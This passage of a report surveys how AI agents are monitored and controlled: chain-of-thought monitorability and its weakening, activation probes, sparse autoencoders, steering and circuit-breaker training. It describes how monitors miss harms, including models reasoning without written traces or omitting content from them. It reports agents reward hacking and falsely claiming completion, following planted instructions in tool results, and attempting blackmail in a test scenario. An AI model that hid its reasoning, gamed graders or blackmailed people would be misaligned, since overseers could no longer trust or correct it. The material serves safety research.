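The share of activity covered is an upper limit on what the monitors can catch. Confirmed cases divided by alerts gives the proportion of alerts that are real, if the reviewers judge them correctly. Neither figure gives the recall, which is the share of harmful actions that the monitors catch, because nobody has counted the ones they missed. A company that reports no confirmed cases may therefore have well-behaved agents or a weak monitor.

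To estimate recall, the company needs cases it already knows are harmful. It can plant harmful transcripts among ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags, though the result holds only for harms that resemble the planted ones. Anthropic estimated recall for one monitor, its permission classifier, by testing it on real cases of overstepping. The test did not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, which the calculation also requires.

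### What the chain of thought adds

A monitor that reads the chain of thought may be able to tell a confused agent from one with a goal of its own, even when their logs are identical. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it in the next step. On hard tasks, the notes are therefore part of how the model reaches its answer rather than commentary added afterwards, which is some reason to take them seriously when monitoring it.

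OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. The company had earlier reported using such monitoring to catch misbehaviour while training a new model. According to Hashim, many people have argued that better monitoring of the reasoning could have let OpenAI stop its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face much sooner.

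Researchers measure how much a monitor can learn from the text by asking it to predict something checkable about the model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three types of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six tests from their collection on 12 models, and gives the monitor the reasoning and task details but not the final answer.

- In an intervention test, researchers add something to the prompt that could influence the answer, such as a hint in a science question. The monitor has to detect the influence.
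- In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied in a proof.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a property of the answer. For example, when a task lacks necessary information, will the model admit this or claim to have finished?

The insurance company would want to know whether an instruction hidden in a document affected its agent's choice of address, whether the agent compared the two firms, and whether it was about to tell the customer it had confirmed an address when it hadn't. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the others.

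### Why written reasoning is an uncertain source

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a sequence of five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor can miss even if the reasoning contains all the information it needs. When several conditions fail, the earliest failed condition shows where monitoring first went wrong.

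A model's written reasoning often leaves out what matters, because the model computes a great deal in its activations without writing it down. Choosing the first of two similar names, for example, takes hardly any written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that even a harder task, which should leave more of a trace, doesn't guarantee that the text includes what matters. The paper distinguishes several levels of need for a chain of thought, rather than asking only whether a model needs one, and separates the steps a model took from the reasons for its answer. For instance, a model might have to write out a long calculation but not why it is doing the calculation.

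Training can make a model's chain of thought less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) collects several causes from earlier research. Developers may train the model against the monitor, or accidentally include the chain of thought in the material that determines the reward. Even if only the final output is rewarded, training can change the reasoning too, because the same model produces both. The paper adds another cause, a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants.

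Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, and traced this to several faulty configurations. It now has technical measures to reduce the risk. It also had to modify its blocking classifier before using a version of it in training, so that the model would not have an incentive to evade the classifier.

Many deployers never receive the full reasoning, as with Codex. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of AI companies' documentation, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's interface could return the reasoning in full or as a summary, but omitted it by default for some of its most capable models. The insurance company may therefore have to monitor a summary written by another model, while the developer can monitor the full reasoning.

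### The decline of chain-of-thought monitoring in 2026

The July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning might be fragile. Early evidence from 2026 was fairly hopeful. In March, OpenAI published tests of controllability, meaning how well a model can control the content of its reasoning when instructed to. Frontier models did surprisingly badly. OpenAI took this as good news, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with more post-training (the training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text) and with longer reasoning.

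In September, the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth". A model with this design passes its internal state through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can compute more before it has to write anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little in one step. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Some researchers objected to the precedent as much as to the size of the change, because they think no company should trade any monitorability for performance.

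Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined four influences: pretraining (the initial stage, in which the model learns to predict text), model architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models produced. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and their colleagues used two indirect measures of monitorability: controllability, and how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning. They used the second because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning may leave a monitor nothing to read.

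For pretraining, the important quantity is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability p(i) to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(i))

A model has lower perplexity when it gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and so do models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

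The perplexity result is the most troubling, because pretraining works by lowering perplexity. A developer could stop training on the chain of thought, but it cannot avoid this cause of the decline without giving up a main source of better models. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks they can do without written reasoning.

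The result on controllability is harder to interpret because it seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding in March that control falls with more post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. Control and monitorability are also only loosely related. Across its 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship varied with what the researchers told the model to control and with the test of monitorability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

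AISI reached a similar overall conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based on interviews with 25 experts, on how oversight might degrade. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are now weakening. Taylor and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

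In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without written working even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

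The 40-minute figure for maths problems may not apply to planning a harmful action. If it does, a model could work out a plan that would take a skilled person half an hour and leave no sign of it in the text that a monitor reads.

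## Reading a model's activations

Reasoning that a model never writes down still takes place in its activations, and whoever runs the model can record them. They are hard to interpret because the activations for a single token are thousands of unlabelled numbers. A probe tests for one property that its builders chose in advance, such as whether a request looks harmful. Other tools don't require choosing a property in advance. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many candidate features, and some language models can describe activations in words.

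### Building a probe

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. To get labelled examples, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write messages to fit them. The early messages relied too much on particular words, so the researchers varied the tone, length and language, and used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove messages whose labels could be guessed from such words.

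They then ran the messages through Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, and recorded its activations at layer 31 of 80, which had worked best in early trials. The simplest kind of probe turns such activations into a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one number for each activation, and b is a constant. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its number in w and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then

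w·h + b = 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

Training adjusts w and b but does not change the model. The penalty for each example is −ln(p) if the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − p) if the label is "harmless". At p = 0.82, the penalty is 0.20 for a harmful example and 1.70 for a harmless one, so confident mistakes have the most influence on w and b.

The developer also has to choose a threshold. The toy example scored 0.82, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag it and one of 0.9 would not. That score doesn't mean an 82% chance of harm, particularly if half of the training examples were harmful and almost none of the real ones are. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, describes a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, and picks the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. Because attacks are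 rare, false alarms on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, compared with 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

Finally, the probe needs to be tested on data unlike its training examples. McKenzie and colleagues used six datasets that included medical notes, mental-health conversations and tool use. Their best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across them. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

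### One score for a long conversation

A model produces a separate list of activations for each token in a conversation, and the probe has to combine them into one score. Averaging can dilute a short harmful passage in a long document, while taking the highest score lets a single odd token trigger an alert. Google DeepMind compared several methods on prompts of up to about a million tokens, using probes trained only on short prompts.

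| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights in training, highest scores in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average almost never caught attacks in long prompts, although it missed only 14% of attacks in short prompts. Training on long prompts also helped, but was 22 times as expensive. This choice matters a great deal for agents, because a run with hundreds of tool calls can produce a very long text with only one harmful line.

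### Why a probe costs little to run

A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds only the multiplication and the sum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion weights, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

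The software also has to copy the activations out of the model. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed this step for one layer of a model with 7 billion weights. Copying caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and slowed the model by 0.067% when it handled eight. These figures don't include labelling examples, testing the probe and reviewing its alerts, which take more work.

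### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation seldom has a clear meaning, because a model represents many more concepts than a layer has numbers, and each number plays a part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = φ(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂z + b₂

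The autoencoder learns the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and the function φ sets most entries of z to zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding h accurately with few active entries. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model summarise them in a short label.

These labels can be wrong. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be risky. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the most useful features had plausible labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, one of the five most useful features was labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges". Either the label misdescribes the feature, or the feature responds to something that was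 only correlated with risky calls in the data. Tatsat and Shater also warn that features may change with the model version and how the autoencoder was built.

The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so a probe that reads its features may lose information. In one test, probes on raw activations correctly identified whether the next step required a tool 81.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma, compared with 75.3% and 71.4% for probes on the features. Tatsat and Shater, of the bank Barclays, still prefer the features for settings such as finance, where a reviewer may need to see which features triggered a warning.

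### Descriptions in words

Engineers can also feed the activations to a language model trained to describe them. An engineer at the insurance company could record the agent's activations as it chose the law firm's address, insert them into the describing model's input, and add a question such as "What is the agent unsure about?" The output would be a sentence, and no one would need to build a detector for that particular doubt in advance.

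A language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not the activations support it. If the answer is "two firms have similar names", the describing model may have found this in the activations, or it may have guessed from its own knowledge of how such errors happen. It may also have recovered the text of the search results, which the engineer could have read directly. Li and colleagues raised this problem in the title of their 2025 paper, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which Gao cites among earlier warnings about shortcuts in reading activations. A simple check is to give the describing model only the agent's text. If it gives the same answer, the activations added nothing to it.

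### Whether the model represents the harm

The argument for relying on a probe assumes that the model represents the harmful property somewhere in its activations, and that the probe tracks that property rather than something that usually accompanies it. It also assumes that the probe will keep tracking the property on new tasks and after retraining.

There is good evidence that activations contain information about what an agent should do next. Tatsat and Shater used a probe that reads a model's activations, averaged over the last 32 tokens before each step in recorded agent runs. When they replayed held-out runs with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one. The probe detected the need for a tool in about three quarters of those failures (258 of 343).

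Activations can also contain signs of a coming mistake. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) recorded models' activations during the first 128 tokens of their solutions to maths problems. A standard probe predicted from these activations whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.78. This is encouraging for catching honest errors such as the misdirected email. But the probe may have learned to recognise hard problems, on which models fail more often, without the model representing that this particular solution was going wrong.

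A probe can't detect an error from an agent's activations if the agent has no information that points to the error. When the insurance company's `contact-finder` passes only one of two addresses to `mailer`, nothing in `mailer`'s input indicates that a second firm exists, so its activations will look like those of an agent sending an ordinary email. A probe on `contact-finder`, which had both names in its context, would have a better chance of detecting the error.

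Gao expresses this limit mathematically. Let O be everything the model has read, A its activations and Y the outcome that the monitor is trying to predict. The model computes A entirely from O, so

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once you know O, the activations provide no further information about Y. A probe can still be useful, because the model may already have done the hard work of extracting the relevant facts from a long text. A company that receives only a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't have all of O, so the activations could contain information missing from the text it receives.

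### The property or something that accompanies it

A probe can easily end up detecting a correlate of a property instead of the property itself. McKenzie and colleagues built a probe for high-stakes messages, and it gave a high score to a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. When they removed the word "emergency", the score fell below the threshold. The probe made the opposite error on requests that used ethical language for unethical purposes, such as advocating "responsible money laundering". It made these errors even though they had filtered the training data to prevent reliance on individual words.

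The labels may describe something other than the harm. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels to tool calls mostly by type: looking something up is low-risk, creating a file is medium-risk, and sending a message or running a command is high-risk. Every email from the insurance company's agent would count as high-risk, whether or not the address was right, so even a probe that learned these labels perfectly would not help find the misdirected one.

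For GPT-OSS, the risk probe was right on 90.3% of tool calls, only slightly better than the 88.8% a program would get by always answering "low", since 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. The probe was more useful for finding high-risk calls. It identified 49 of the 69 and wrongly labelled 20 of the other 918 calls as high-risk. It can pick out consequential types of action reasonably well, which could help a company decide which calls to hold for approval.

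One remedy is to train the probe on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Google DeepMind did this with questions about past security breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses. The probe it selected for further tests still flagged 6.7% of such questions in new data, compared with 0.7% of ordinary requests. The probe therefore still responds partly to the topic, but it has clearly learned more than the topic, since it flagged so few of these questions.

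Researchers can also remove features and see how the probe's answer changes. When Tatsat and Shater set the ten most important features for GPT-OSS to zero, the tool-need probe's answer changed on four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed only one answer in ten. These tests identify which features the probe relies on, but they don't establish that the model uses the same features to decide whether to call a tool. Establishing that would require changing the activations while the model runs.

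### New tasks

Probes often keep some of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, but how much they keep varies with the property they detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on invented messages, and the probes ranked real messages well. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the results further. Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probes also transferred fairly well to a different benchmark, where they matched the correct label on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma.

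Their risk probes matched the labels on fewer than half of the steps there. In one stock-trading task, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high-risk, including one that only looked up account information. Only the step that placed an order was high-risk according to the benchmark's labels. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, because Tatsat and Shater had to fit the new tools into their old risk categories. A company that installs new tools would face the same problem and could not assume that a risk score means what it did before.

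### After retraining

A probe can fail after retraining even when the model still represents the property. Suppose that fine-tuning, a further round of training for a particular use, swaps the two activations in the toy example. The same text now gives h = (−1, 2). With the old w and b,

w·h + b = 1.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = −1.5

and p falls from 0.82 to 0.18. The information is all still there, but the probe looks for it in the wrong place.

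In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often updating a model makes probes trained on it less accurate. Duan trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training run. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases.

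How often probes had a large drop also depended on the property they were detecting. Across all the updates, probes for personal data had a large drop in 57% of cases, while probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes had one in 8%. This is a problem for the insurance company, which would probably want to detect personal data and might well fine-tune a model on its own cases.

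The damage seems to be repairable. New probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information without erasing it. Duan also tried realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no new labels and fixed all 111 failed cases in the repair test. But someone has to notice the failure first, so Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning.

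Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the problem by using angles in place of the activations themselves. They choose a fixed set of several hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by the angle between its activations u and each anchor's activations v:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

In the toy example, swapping the two activations for every text leaves all the angles the same, so a probe that reads the angles still works. It can also work on a different model if that model has processed the same anchors. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score for random guessing. They also held up better than standard probes after updates. Some transfers failed even though the new model still represented the property, so a company would need to test a transferred probe before relying on it.

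### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A probe with a high AUROC may still make a poor alarm. Suppose a test has 100 harmless cases and 10 harmful ones. Six of the harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94 score lower, so the AUROC is 0.94. To catch even one harmful case, the company has to set the threshold low enough to flag those six harmless ones too. If it can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases, the probe won't catch any of the harmful ones.

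Gao found almost exactly this with a real agent. The agent, built on a model with 7 billion weights, read tool results that contained planted instructions, and a probe predicted before the next action whether the agent would follow them. Each case was ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case. One version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. But with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once.

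The version Gao chose in advance as the main one caught two of the 38. With a looser threshold, meant to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 20, but the false-alarm rate was 18.7%. Such a large overshoot is unlikely to be due to chance, and Gao attributes it to a difference between the cases used to set the threshold and those in the test.

A threshold also needs enough harmless cases behind it. Suppose a company collects m harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The threshold is too low if all m cases happen to score below the level that 5% of harmless cases exceed, and the probability of that is 0.95^m. To keep this probability under 5%, the company needs

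m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

or 59 cases. In another of Gao's tests, on an agent that used business software through a web browser, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but only 23 independent harmless cases were available. Gao's procedure therefore refused to set any threshold.

These results come from a single layer of one fairly small model, and the 38 harmful cases fell just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. The probes were more useful on two datasets without agents, one of them from McKenzie and colleagues. On these datasets, monitors that combined activations with text caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at the 5% setting. In McKenzie and colleagues' own tests, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They conclude that such a probe shouldn't interrupt users by itself but could work well as a first filter.

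### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes as a first filter, so a false alarm from the probe uses some extra computing time but doesn't interrupt anyone. Google DeepMind reports that its research informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. In the design it tested, the probe decides cases where its score is very high or very low and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to a language model.

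Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's system, which looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe reads every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

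These scores are taken before the sigmoid, so they can be negative, and a strongly negative score from the classifier can outweigh a positive one from the probe.

Anthropic tested the system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system requires roughly 1% more computation. The low flag rate suggests that few ordinary users would notice the system, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful exchanges the system catches. Probes, like other monitors, are less reliable when people deliberately try to evade them.

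Both systems look for people who misuse a model, not for agents that make mistakes while working for honest customers. Even with access to the model's activations, the insurance company could catch the misdirected file only by collecting examples of right and wrong addresses, training its own probe and retesting it whenever the model changed.

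## Changing a model's activations or weights

A probe can detect that the insurance company's agent is about to guess between two addresses, but it doesn't stop the agent from guessing. Engineers who can read the model's activations can also change them, which changes what the model computes next. They can do this at every token while the agent runs, or retrain the model so that its weights produce different activations from then on.

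### Pushing along a direction

Steering begins with contrasting examples. The company's engineers could collect runs in which the agent guesses between two similar names, and runs in which it asks the customer. They would record the activations at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract the "asking" average from the "guessing" average. They would then scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction d that points from asking towards guessing. Anything else that differs between the two sets also affects d, so the runs should match in every other respect.

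While the agent works, the software replaces the activations h with

h − αd

where α is a strength that the engineers choose. Alternatively, the software can remove whatever component h has along d:

h − (h·d)d

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along d is

h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

Removing the component along d gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along d is 0. Subtracting 3d instead gives (0.2, −1.4), whose component along d is −1. This overshoots and shifts the activations towards asking, so the agent might ask the customer to confirm things she has already told it.

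The same push can also be too weak. If another text has a component of 5, subtracting 3d leaves 2, as much as the first text had before steering, so no single strength suits both texts. Removal subtracts each text's full component, but the resulting zero may be the wrong amount, since ordinary harmless text may have a typical component well above or below zero.

A method called activation capping changes only the activations that fall outside a normal range. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the direction v runs from other characters that a model can play towards its default character, the helpful assistant. The software sets a floor τ for the component along v:

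h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is already at least τ, the formula changes nothing. Otherwise, it raises h·v to exactly τ. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the example activations (2, 1) become (2.6, 1.8). The researchers measured h·v over 912,000 responses and got the best balance between safety and capability with τ at the 25th percentile. The threshold may need recalibrating for each language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer.

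Steering a model too strongly along the same direction can make its answers cryptic. The researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, the model answered that a laboratory in China had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and when they steered it harder, it gave cryptic advice about being free. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that told models to play a villain. Without steering, those prompts had worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model.

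### From sentiment to tool calls

Most of these techniques date from 2023 and 2024. *REVEAL* (2026) traces the framework to *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), which distinguished reading a model's representations from controlling them. Also in 2023, Turner and colleagues built steering directions from pairs of prompts, and Li and colleagues used *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models' answers more truthful. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many contrasting examples, and Arditi and colleagues studied a direction connected with refusing requests.

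These early studies mostly steered single answers. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) was an early attempt to design a steering method for agents, based on how they represent uncertainty. More recent work steers the choice of tool. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports that adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the model's choice from one tool to the other, and that the model also wrote the call's arguments in the new tool's format. In that experiment, the model chose from a menu in a single turn, which is much easier than a long run in which each result affects the next decision.

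### Changes that stay in the weights

Steering lasts only as long as the software applies it. Retraining changes the weights, and the new behaviour then needs no extra code.

In the simplest kind of retraining, engineers collect examples of approved behaviour, such as an agent asking which firm the customer means, and fine-tune the model to make those responses more likely. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback, they judge only the outputs, and the training can change the model internally in ways the developer would not have wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. They also note that the people who rate outputs can be inconsistent or systematically wrong.

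Other training methods aim at the activations. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced "circuit breakers", which train a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal representation. The training penalises similarity between the old and new activations on harmful texts, and any change at all on harmless ones:

harmful text: max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

harmless text: |h_new − h_old|

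The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activations for a harmful text were (2, 1), new ones of (−1, 2) would bring the first penalty to zero. The model can then no longer continue the harmful text as it used to, and often produces nonsense instead.

Unlearning tries to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. A 2024 method by Li and colleagues pushes the activations for texts on that subject towards a fixed random direction, and keeps the activations for other texts close to their original values. Developers can also use labelled features to retrain a model. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to safety, and confines fine-tuning to the part of the model's internal space that those features span.

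| Method | What it changes | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, removal, capping | Activations, while the software applies it | A direction for one chosen property |
| Fine-tuning through selected features | Weights | Features that engineers have labelled |
| Circuit breakers | Weights | Whatever activations harmful texts produce |
| Knowledge removal by the 2024 method | Weights | Whatever activations texts on one subject produce |
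| Fine-tuning on approved examples | Weights | The text of the outputs |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Weights | People's ratings of the outputs |

Only the methods in the first two rows involve an internal feature that someone has identified and named. Circuit breakers and knowledge removal also act on the model's internal state, but the engineers supply texts and don't need to know which features those texts activate.

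### Steering an agent away from cheating

An agent reward hacks when it earns a good score without doing the task properly. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested steering as a way to reduce this in a text game of household tasks. They added shortcuts that let an agent choose an easy grader or simply claim to have finished. They then fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two.

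A classifier scored each token of the agent's reasoning from 0 to 1 for how much its activations resembled reward hacking. To steer the model, Wilhelm and Kao found a direction d by contrasting activations from harmless and reward-hacking examples, then subtracted αd from the model's activations at every step, with α = 0.25. The table gives their results for Qwen, the model family with the clearest effects. The last column shows the drop in the score that agents earned without completing the task.

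| Fine-tuning data | Average hack score | Actions that exploited a shortcut | Fall in undeserved score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.50 | 0.3% | Not reported |
| Mix05 | 0.82 | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| Mix10 | 0.28 | 4.9% | 2.0 |
| Mix50 | 0.89 | 45.0% | 2.2 |
| Reward hacking only | 0.97 | 1.9% | Not reported |

Steering clearly reduced how often the Mix10 and Mix50 agents chose the easy grader and falsely claimed completion. The effect on Mix05 was smaller, and its false claims did not fall. The paper doesn't give the undeserved scores before steering, so the percentage by which they fell can't be calculated.

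Wilhelm and Kao list task success among their measures but give no separate figure for it, so their results don't establish whether the steered agents did more of the household tasks or only cheated less. They also published only a selection of the effects. Steering only when a score passed a threshold had uneven results, and they describe steering as a way to probe whether the direction matters, "rather than a complete mitigation".

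The table also shows why such a threshold is hard to set. The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest hack score but exploited shortcuts in 1.9% of its actions, while Mix50 had a slightly lower score and did so in 45%. When Wilhelm and Kao flagged the riskiest 20% of steps by hack activations alone, they caught 68% of the steps that came just before an exploit. They caught only 19.7% of the steps that came just before a bad action of any kind, no better than flagging steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty and facts about the situation raised this to 30.6%. Because more than half of all steps preceded a bad action, even a perfect monitor that flagged 20% of steps could have caught only about 38% of those.

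*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, reports the missing figure on capability, though for a different agent. It tested a coding model on 103 tasks and subtracted a "cheating direction" from the model's activations. Steering throughout each run reduced cheating from 7.8% of tasks to 1.0%, but it also reduced honest solutions from 23.3% to 13.5%. Steering only while the model read the task left cheating at 3.8% and reduced honest solutions by about as much. On the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, however, steering during reading alone eliminated cheating. This suggests that whether the model cheats is largely determined before it writes any code.

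These were small or deliberately corrupted models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes steering a much more capable one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. On coding tasks with impossible requirements, adding the "calm" direction reduced cheating and adding the "desperate" direction increased it. The two directions had the same effects on blackmail in a scenario set in a fictional company. An early version of the model attempted blackmail in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does.

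"Anger" had a less regular effect. A moderate amount made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model revealed the secret to the whole company and so lost its leverage. An engineer who tested only moderate strengths would have predicted the wrong behaviour at high ones. Increasing "desperate" also made the model cheat in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a monitor that checked the text for agitation would have missed it. Anthropic warns against training a model to suppress emotional expression, because such training rewards the text and the model may learn to hide the representation while keeping it.

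### AgentLens and the cost of a strong push

*AgentLens* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *Agent MechSuits*, is the most direct test of steering as a safeguard for agents that run commands. It covers agents built on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which were given 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks in sealed-off Linux environments. Before each command, a probe estimates whether the agent is about to do something harmful. If the probe predicts harm, the software adds the same amount α to ten activations in one layer at every input token.

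The software also has to choose α. For each alarm, a separate language model tries different strengths and scores each resulting command for safety and usefulness. The search takes about eight attempts on average, and the software uses the one with the best combined score.

| Average over three models | Harmful steps carried out | Broken output |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.0% | 2.2% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 64.8% | 3.7% |
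| AgentLens | 13.4% | 18.5% |

Output counts as broken if the model repeats itself or stops mid-sentence. The language model that judged the outcomes was instructed to count a step as safe if the agent did nothing concretely dangerous, so the increase in broken output could have raised the safety score. Some of the safety gain on Llama, which had the most broken output (28.3%), may come from disabling the agent rather than redirecting it.

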